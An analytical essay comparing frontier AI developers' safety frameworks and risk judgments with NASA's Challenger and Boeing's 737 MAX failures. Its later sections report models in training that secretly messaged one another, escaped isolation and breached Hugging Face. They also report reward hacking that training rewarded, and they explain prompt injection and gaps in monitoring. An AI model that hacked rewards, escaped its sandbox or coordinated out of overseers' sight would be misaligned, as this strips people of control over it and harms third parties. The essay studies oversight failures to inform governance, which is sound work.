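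OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that strong safeguards on one model do less good when people can get the same help elsewhere. As a result, if one company decides a failure is not credible, a more careful company may guard against it less.

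Governments have begun to regulate AI developers, but each developer still chooses where to put its risk thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company that signs must define measurable levels for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes both passages. These rules do constrain developers, because a developer that has published a threshold cannot quietly move it.

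OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. It wanted this documentation to develop into safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but it leaves open who decides whether the proof is good enough.

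### Few accidents to learn from

No general-purpose AI model is known to have caused harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. But by the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, developers would need about 300 releases without a disaster to show that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100 per release. Even that calculation assumes that all releases are alike. Developers release a new model because it can do things the old one could not, so a clean record with weaker models is poor evidence about a stronger one.

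Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argued that people treat such a record as good evidence anyway. In their account, each generation of models deployed without a catastrophe raises the risk people accept for the next, which makes stricter standards harder to defend. Vaughan found the same mechanism in NASA's decisions about the seals.

One answer is that developers do not have to wait for accidents. They can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, at far less expense than a shuttle flight, and they can learn from near misses. In one near miss, in July 2026, OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NASA managers could have used near misses to correct their failure estimate years before Challenger.

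Tests of ability, like NASA's criticality categories, describe what could happen but not how likely it is. To get from "this model could help a novice make a weapon" to a probability of disaster, someone has to estimate how many people would try, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how many would fail for other reasons. OpenAI has committed to evaluating the likelihood of severe harm but does not say what probability would be low enough. Without that threshold, two reviewers can agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the failure is credible.

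When data is scarce, people can overestimate the probability of an accident as easily as they underestimate it, and NASA's reliability analysts did overestimate it during Apollo. OpenAI also notes that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. If estimates consistently err in one direction, something other than the lack of data must be causing it.

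### What it costs to call a failure credible

Judging a failure credible can interrupt a company's work on a product. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. OpenAI therefore paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

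OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, and wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had done so "at a real competitive cost". In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that during such a pause people "are unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs meet the requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

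Ignoring a risk can cost a developer money, just as taking it seriously can. The main objection to the argument is that developers already lose money on unsafe models through legal liability, damage to their reputation and lost customers.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains how US negligence law could influence which AI failures developers treat as credible. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself by showing that its competitors had ignored the same failure. Courts could also use voluntary standards to help judge what was reasonable. Judges, attorneys and insurers told researchers studying the nuclear industry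 that good records of how a company manages its risks can lower its liability and make insurance easier to get.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it has, so damage beyond that falls on the victims or the government. In the US, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues noted that this cap doesn't limit the harm itself. A court must also be able to trace the damage to a particular model. In early 2025, the EU abandoned a proposed directive on liability for AI.

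Liability can discourage a company from writing down what it fears. A developer that records a failure as credible and releases the model anyway has created evidence that it knew of the danger. It can avoid creating that evidence by never examining the question, although a court may still find that it should have examined it. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies formally followed the rules.

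Customers push for safety when they would suffer from the failure. A bank that uses an AI model to write software has good reason to demand that the model not introduce security flaws. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that would refuse to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the bank would bear almost none of the harm.

A severe rating does not always prevent sales, either. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers while rating it Critical in cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. These customers wanted the dangerous ability, so the rating may even have helped sell the product. This weakens the claim that developers lose by calling a failure credible, at least for cybersecurity. The example applies much less to loss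 of control, because nobody wants to buy a model that escapes supervision.

### When a precaution pays for society but not for the firm

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a disaster would do $1,000 billion of damage, and a developer can halve its probability, p, by spending $1 billion on precautions. The precautions then prevent an expected loss of p times $500 billion, so they are worth more to society than they cost when p is above 1 in 500, or 0.2 percent.

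If the developer would bear only 1 percent of the damage, or $10 billion, through lawsuits and lost business, the precautions would save it p times $5 billion, so they would pay for themselves only when p is above 20 percent. If everyone agreed that the probability was 2 percent, the precautions would be worth $10 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer, which would have to spend $1 billion on them.

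In general, precautions that halve a risk pay when its probability is above twice their cost divided by the loss. Liability, reputation, customers and competition all enter the calculation by changing the cost or the loss:

| Who decides, and what they take into account | Net cost of precautions | Loss in a disaster | Precautions pay above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $1,000 billion | 0.2% |
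| Developer that bears 1 percent of the harm | $1 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| The same developer, if a disaster would also cost it $90 billion in lost business | $1 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
| The same developer, if safety-minded customers bring in $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 2% |
| The same developer, if it loses $1 billion in sales to rivals while it waits | $2 billion | $10 billion | 40% |

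The objections about reputation and customers are therefore strong. Either one could lower the developer's threshold from 20 percent to 2 percent, at which point it would just break even on the precautions, but its threshold would still be ten times society's. Liability is least effective for the largest disasters, where it matters most. If the disaster did $10,000 billion of damage and the developer could still lose no more than $10 billion, society's threshold would fall to 0.02 percent, but the developer's would stay at 20 percent.

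Competition discourages precautions because a developer that delays a product to take them can lose customers to a rival. Society loses little when a customer switches, so the lost sale should not count against the precautions. If the rival takes no precautions, the switch may also bring back some of the risk that the careful developer removed. If all developers accepted the same delay, they would not lose sales to one another because of it. OpenAI made this case in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

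OpenAI proposed that shared standards rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between developers, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI published. Even with a common threshold, companies that measured their own models would still have an incentive to judge them favorably.

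### From a cheaper answer to a lower estimate

In the example, everyone agreed that the probability was 2 percent. The developer declined to pay because it would bear so little of the harm, and it had no need to deceive itself or anyone else. Incentives affect the estimate itself once a rule ties spending to it.

Suppose the developer has promised to guard against any disaster with a probability above 1 percent. It would then have to spend $1 billion on precautions if it estimated the probability at 2 percent, but not if it estimated 0.5 percent. If the true figure is 2 percent, skipping the precautions adds only $100 million to the developer's own expected losses. The lower estimate is therefore worth $900 million to the company, and with so little data, both estimates may be easy to defend.

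This matters most when the people who want precautions bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did, because the developer can then act on the lower estimate until someone disproves it. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it put the burden on the people who wanted to proceed. It imposed restrictions based on preliminary evidence, before it had classified the model.

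Astra is good evidence against the strong form of the argument, that money always decides. OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level. By then it had delayed work on the model. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary decisions, because OpenAI's systems had just broken into another company and the public was watching. OpenAI maintained that the breach was not the only reason for its stricter measures, but after such an incident, a reassuring rating could easily have cost the company more than a Critical one.

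A further objection is that people make a company's estimates, and some of them care about strangers. An executive who counted harm to everyone equally would use society's threshold of 0.2 percent, whatever threshold followed from the company's accounts. This could happen, and it would be unfair to assume that safety staff do not mean what they say. But the engineers and managers at NASA also cared about the crew, some of whom they knew. Good intentions affect how much weight people give to a risk they believe in, but do little to correct a belief that the risk is tiny.

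### How Boeing classified a flight-control failure

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a company judging its own product under commercial pressure. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to react as if the nose was too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it.

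Barkett and colleagues traced the design to competition with Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing could design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the existing 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and if regulators certified the result as a variant of the old model, airlines would avoid costly simulator training for pilots. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

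Aviation regulators require manufacturers to classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic by its effects. The worse the class, the rarer the failure has to be, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it with a familiar procedure. Its simulator tests had not reproduced the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

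Boeing's classification of the failure depended entirely on the assumption that pilots would react in time. A failure that was only a nuisance when they did could destroy the aircraft when they did not. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing then gave MCAS more authority over the aircraft during development and let it act on one sensor. Had Boeing classed the failure as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

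The committee also found that competition with Airbus had put the program under heavy pressure to hold down costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Judging MCAS to be more dangerous would have made that training harder to avoid. Boeing therefore had a direct financial interest in a technical judgment about how pilots react, though this does not prove that any engineer chose the lower class for that reason.

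Unlike NASA, Boeing had an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. But Boeing employees acting as the agency's authorized representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work. Barkett and colleagues report that FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about the process. They see the same arrangement in AI, where the company that wants to release a model also defines the tests, runs them and enforces the rules.

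The crashes are also evidence against part of the incentive argument. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost billions of dollars. Even before the crashes, Boeing faced strict liability to passengers' families and had a reputation to protect and airline customers who cared a great deal about safety. A well-informed company that cared only about profit would have paid for a second sensor. Boeing's decision is easier to explain if its managers believed the failure was manageable and commercial pressure gave them a reason not to test that belief. Making AI developers pay for more of the harm they cause would therefore help only if they first recognized that the harm was possible.

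One case can't show how often such pressure leads to a bad classification. Barkett and colleagues chose the 737 MAX, Challenger and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Aircraft makers have classified thousands of other failures while competing for sales, and commercial flying is still very safe.

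### How NASA's position differed

NASA bore much more of the harm from its mistakes than an AI developer might. When Challenger broke up, the agency lost its astronauts, one of its four orbiters and the use of the other three for more than two years. In the example's terms, its share of the harm was close to 100 percent, so nearly the same threshold would have suited both NASA and society. An unequal division of harm therefore cannot explain why NASA flew with damaged seals. It could affect an AI developer's decisions, because the developer's worst failures would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company. The comparison with Challenger leaves out this problem, so in that respect it may understate the danger with AI.

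Morton Thiokol's managers had a commercial reason to please NASA, but NASA's engineers inspected the company's hardware, disputed its measurements and usually demanded proof that a motor was safe. A frontier AI developer's customers mostly see a finished product. The developer designs the model, tests it, uses it internally and decides whether to release it, combining roles that Thiokol, Marshall and NASA headquarters divided among them.

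AI developers also face a different kind of pressure from NASA's. NASA depended on Congress for its budget and had promised more flights than it could deliver, but it would not have lost its place in the market by waiting two days for warmer weather. AI developers release competing models within weeks of one another, so even a short delay can lose customers. But a developer that finds a problem after release can often restrict the model, add safeguards or withdraw it, whereas nobody could call back a shuttle once its boosters had ignited. Being able to act after release helps least with the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely, because it selects them partly for being immediate or impossible to remedy.

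Investigators also had access to NASA's records that they may never have to a company's. Vaughan could reconstruct the seal decisions because a government agency had kept the documents and a presidential commission had collected them, though only after a shuttle was lost.

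## Whether AI developers show the same pattern

Outsiders have to judge AI developers by the rules they publish, their accounts of incidents and what their staff say in public. Barkett and colleagues used such material to argue that the companies may be drifting toward failure as NASA did. They admitted that they had no "smoking gun" and that "consistency is not proof", because their evidence fits the normalization of deviance but also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

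### Four mechanisms and a test

Barkett and colleagues took four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and looked for each one in AI development.

| Mechanism | At NASA | What Barkett and colleagues see at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A flight schedule beyond the agency's means | Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe return made the next approval easier | Companies treat good test scores and trouble-free releases as evidence of safety |
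| Structural secrecy | Warnings about the seals stopped at Marshall | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Safety staff reported to the managers whose hardware they checked | Developers define, run and enforce their own tests |

Some of these claims have weak support. Barkett and colleagues wrote that the burden of proof in AI development has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to the shift at NASA. Of the four works they cited in support, three date from 2014 to 2018, years before the current race to release chatbots. Those three can give reasons to expect a shift, but they are too early to document one. The evidence for the shift at NASA was sworn testimony from people who had been on the Challenger teleconference.

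Barkett and colleagues proposed a more useful test. If a company is learning, its rules should change when it discovers something about safety, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing risk, its rules should loosen after competitive events, and provisions for adjusting to rivals should become entrenched. They suggested using the test to classify successive versions of safety frameworks, but left that work to others.

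### What prompted each change in the rules

OpenAI's April 2025 revision contains evidence for both readings. One reason OpenAI gave for it was that it could now "develop and deploy better models more often than ever" and needed tests that could keep up. OpenAI also introduced the clause that lets it relax safeguards after a rival's less careful release. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause at the time. Both changes respond to the pace of the industry. But OpenAI also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked risk and added formal reports on whether its safeguards work. It can use the clause on rivals only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done.

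Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to classify. The policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, but version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who said the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies usually prefer to attribute a change to safety rather than competition, so Kaplan's explanation deserves more weight than a denial of competitive pressure would.

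Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous ability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. In his account, the company revised the policy partly because of what it had learned, since evaluators have less reason to distort a result that no longer stops the company's work.

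The drawback is that an honest result then has less effect. The same thing happened at NASA in 1982 and 1983, when Marshall correctly reclassified the field joint and headquarters waived the requirement that the joint no longer met.

Some changes fit neither side of the test because they followed new laws. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for the same reason.

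After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its practices. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier flagship, uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access.

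| Date | Change | What the company was responding to | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after a rival's release | Competition | Looser, if OpenAI uses the clause |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Competition, and pressure on its own evaluators | Looser |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for regulators | New laws | More disclosure |
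| August 2026 | OpenAI monitors more of its training and tests | The July incident and a more capable model | Stricter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI describes safety reviews at each stage | The July incident and more capable models | Stricter |

In this short list, developers loosened rules in response to competition and tightened them in response to safety problems. Learning and normalization therefore seem to occur together, which the test does not allow for. NASA also did both in 1985, when it adopted a stronger leak check for the nozzle joints and sped up work on a new design while Mulloy kept waiving the launch constraint.

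The dates alone would show very little, because developers release competing models so often that almost any revision will follow a rival's release by a few weeks, whatever prompted the revision. Anyone applying the test has to rely on the reasons companies give. The stricter rules are also only months old, and they have not yet been in force at a time when the incident has faded from memory and a rival has pulled ahead.

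### Rules that turned out not to apply

A company can also loosen a rule without rewriting it, by deciding that the rule does not cover a particular case. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to be rated High in cybersecurity. Safety experts said the rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment and that it had failed to do so (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

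The framework's wording favors the critics. In describing the danger, OpenAI wrote that strong cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model get around the company's controls. But its list of required safeguards for the High level includes protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, since one can argue that a safeguard is needed only where the danger it addresses exists. But OpenAI wrote less confidently in its own safety report for the model. According to Gallagher, it said in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard.

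OpenAI's reading has a more serious problem. The company said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so under its reading a safeguard would be necessary only after someone had shown that the model had an ability nobody could reliably measure. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar demand when they were asked to show that cold seals would fail and lacked the measurements to do it.

Fortune pointed out that the models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. Those were different models, tested five months later, so the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability. It is also unclear whether safeguards for large-scale internal use would have covered the tests in which the incident began. But the incident does show how soon long-range autonomy, the condition OpenAI could not measure, became important.

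Elon Musk's company xAI made a plainer exception. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, because they often act on their own.

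The explanation resembles Mulloy's claim after flight 51-B that the erosion limit applied only to a ring that had sealed. But Mulloy had a physical reason for the distinction and an idea of how to catch bad rings, while xAI, by Gallagher's account, relied only on the model's intended use.

Google's case is less clear. Google had promised in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026, a new version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been using that newer model. If Google did run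 the extra evaluations, its main failure was in what it told the public.

Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies, so the examples don't show how often companies kept an inconvenient rule. They do show that a developer facing an awkward result can decide for itself what its own rule means, whereas in the shuttle program Thiokol and Marshall could at least argue with each other about a joint.

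### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report on the July incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a communication failure much like NASA's. In May 2026, models in training began leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July, after the models' activity had disabled an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident and its security team began repairs. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

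Tests resumed once the repairs seemed sufficient. By 8 July the models had found new ways to communicate and get online, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigators then connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.

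One group had seen the warning signs and another had the authority to act on them, which is what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy. The case fits normalization less well, because NASA's officials formally accepted the damage to the seals, while OpenAI's report does not describe anyone deciding that secret messages between models were an acceptable risk. OpenAI wrote this account itself, although the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior separately and published their own report.

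Cheating is a better candidate for normalization. Developers have known for years about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI wrote that most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, and that it had invested heavily in finding and fixing them. Its staff reviewed the records after the incident and found that more complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had then rewarded the behavior. Marshall's quality office had similarly never put together its data on damaged seals.

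OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning. For the tests, it relied on isolated environments that it had checked beforehand. It had therefore wrongly treated a breakout from a safety test as less credible than other failures.

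OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test probably makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had expanded it after studying the incident. But such an early alarm suggests that monitoring available at the time might have helped if OpenAI had used it.

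Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, following OpenAI's disclosure, announced signs that its models, too, had broken into real systems in the course of evaluations. Two companies with separate staff and different models had made a similar mistake, so one team's carelessness can't fully explain the incidents. The incidents also weaken one of the main differences between AI models and the shuttle, which is that developers can usually test a model without the danger of a launch. A test of hacking ability can itself do harm if the model reaches systems outside the test.

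### People who left, and a flaw that vendors tolerate

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in June 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. Jan Leike, who had led its alignment work, had left the month before. William Saunders, another former employee, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. Barkett and colleagues report that several departing researchers said standards eroded as one deployment after another passed without visible harm.

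The speakers made these statements before any disaster, so hindsight could not have influenced them, as it could have influenced most of the Challenger testimony. But people who resign over safety are likely to be the most worried employees, and colleagues who stayed may have seen the same decisions and thought them reasonable. Many of the researchers also know one another and read the same arguments, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

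*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower claim, about prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI model reading the text will follow them. Companies know that models cannot reliably resist this, yet more and more of their products let a model act on what it reads without a person checking. Rehberger argues that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

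This is the closest parallel to the O-rings, because the flaw is known, the products depart from an established rule of computer security, and developers carry on because nothing terrible has happened. The lack of a disaster is even weaker evidence of safety than it was for the shuttle, because every launch put the seals under pressure, while a product may have avoided disaster only because no capable attacker has tried yet.

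Rehberger's argument covers ordinary commercial products, though, and most of the harm he had in mind would fall far short of a catastrophe. A company might reasonably accept some data theft in exchange for a useful tool, as banks accept some card fraud. To show normalization, one would need to find that companies had let models do more over time without better evidence that the models could resist attacks. Rehberger reported seeing this, but the passage Willison quoted contains no measurements.

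### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence against the comparison. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on results that were only a few days old. By contrast, NASA headquarters ordered a review of the booster joints in 1984 and waited 16 months for it.

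In August, OpenAI treated uncertainty about a model as a reason for caution. In February, under the same framework, it had decided it could leave out a safeguard even though it could not measure GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. The July incident may have changed the company's attitude, but the August question was also more serious because it concerned the highest level in the framework.

Other decisions slowed the developers' own work. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, held back its largest planned training run and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any incident.

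OpenAI and NASA responded differently when a problem recurred. In September, after OpenAI had put the new controls in place, another model reached the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alarm three minutes later. That month OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models. NASA, by contrast, continued to fly when gas kept getting past nozzle seals that had passed the stronger leak check.

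But stopping work does not rule out normalization, because an organization can stop for the dangers it recognizes and still grow used to another. The engineers who supported flights with damaged seals had also once delayed a launch for two months. OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company, just as NASA stopped flying and redesigned the joint after it had lost a shuttle. It is fairer to compare how each organization acted before the harm, and in June 2026 OpenAI was still running its tests.

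OpenAI's handling of Astra also departed from its plans. Under the 2025 framework, the company was to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls. On 18 August, some training and testing of the model was under way while the company was still rewriting the framework. It confirmed the Critical rating two weeks later.

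This is defensible on the text, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra had reached the level, and OpenAI may have regarded its new controls as the missing standard. But OpenAI wrote that standard when it already had a valuable model to develop. Thiokol likewise set its limit on acceptable erosion in March 1984, a month after a flight returned with an eroded seal. A limit set under those conditions may be sound, but the people setting it know which answer would let work continue.

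OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence. If the account is right, the change could resemble NASA's cuts to its safety staff, or it could mean that more teams now share the work. The number of people doing the work and their authority would matter more than the team's name.

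### Leaders who call the danger large

NASA's managers told the public and Congress that the shuttle was extremely safe, whereas AI executives often warn about their own technology. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human intentions could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up that control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also called the July incident a "warning shot", while no NASA manager spoke of eroded seals in that way before January 1986.

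Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit on their argument, that AI developers are far more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing was, employ substantial safety teams and publish much of the research on what could go wrong. They reply that awareness does not prevent normalization if the organization's structure stays the same, but they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

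The contrast is weaker than it looks, because NASA's figure was for one flight, while AI leaders usually talk about the technology as a whole, over many years and many companies. Suppose an executive puts the chance of an eventual disaster at 10 percent and expects any disaster to come from one of the next 100 major releases, each equally risky. The risk per release is then about 1 in 950. The executive can give a frightening estimate for AI in general and still think that the next model is almost certainly safe.

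The same conversion makes NASA's claim look more extreme. At 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle in 100 flights is 0.1 percent, so an executive who says 10 percent is admitting to 100 times as much risk over the same number of attempts. The difference in attitude is real, but we can learn little from it about whether a developer judges its next release accurately.

Warnings can also be good for business. The essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* attributes to the journalist Karen Hao the view that frontier developers benefit enormously from drawing attention to existential risk and playing down the present harms of their models. A product that could threaten humanity sounds powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Talk of a distant catastrophe can also distract from complaints about current products. Barkett and colleagues write that, for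 some companies, commentary on safety is part of their commercial identity.

If Hao's view is right, developers' incentives are the opposite of NASA's, and the risks they state could be too high. But a developer may gain both from describing future AI as dangerous and from finding that the model it wants to release next month is not, so its general warnings don't show that its judgments are unbiased. Decisions against its commercial interests are better evidence. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain as publicity, since it gave rivals a chance to gain customers.

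Feynman's poll at Marshall was revealing because a manager and three engineers gave numerical estimates for the same event. OpenAI's August announcements about Astra and the July incident describe the models' abilities and the safeguards around them in detail, but don't include an estimate by either managers or staff of the probability of serious harm. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't provide such a comparison either, because the two sides disagreed about what a rule required and neither gave a numerical estimate of the danger.

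A comparison like Feynman's would need people at different levels of one company to answer the same narrow question separately, such as how likely a particular model is to cause a given amount of damage within a year of release. If the managers' estimates were consistently far below those of the staff who test the models, that would be direct evidence that the company shows the same pattern as NASA. Even if the two groups agreed, both might be wrong, as NASA's engineers probably were when they put the risk of the early flights at one in 100.

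## Independent checks on an organization's own risk estimates

Managers and engineers in one organization can agree on an estimate and still be wrong, because they share data, assumptions and an employer. To correct them, an outside checker most needs funding that the project doesn't control, access to the evidence behind a conclusion, freedom to publish, and authority to stop a launch or release. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had no authority to stop it, and Jesse Moore at headquarters, who did, didn't have their evidence.

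A second signature adds little if the second person relies on the first person's work. Suppose a project team misses 10 percent of dangerous faults, and an outside reviewer working separately would miss 20 percent of those. Then 2 percent of dangerous faults get past both. But if the reviewer has to accept the team's analysis half the time, and so misses whatever the team missed, 6 percent get past both. The reviewer then catches 40 percent of the faults the team missed, instead of 80 percent.

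### The shuttle's software testers

One part of the shuttle program, the flight software, already had a good check before Challenger. The orbiter's computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code and controlled the whole ascent and much of the descent. Programmers tested each new line, then each module, then the complete system. A separate verification group then tested the finished software as a customer would, taking what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" toward the developers. The group had found only about six errors, and staff studied how each had arisen to avoid repeating it.

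Under the shuttle program's rules, verification tested whether the software was safe and did not count as part of making it safe, so the developers could not rely on the verification group to catch their errors. At the booster joints, by contrast, officials accepted damage to one O-ring partly because they were counting on the other to seal the joint.

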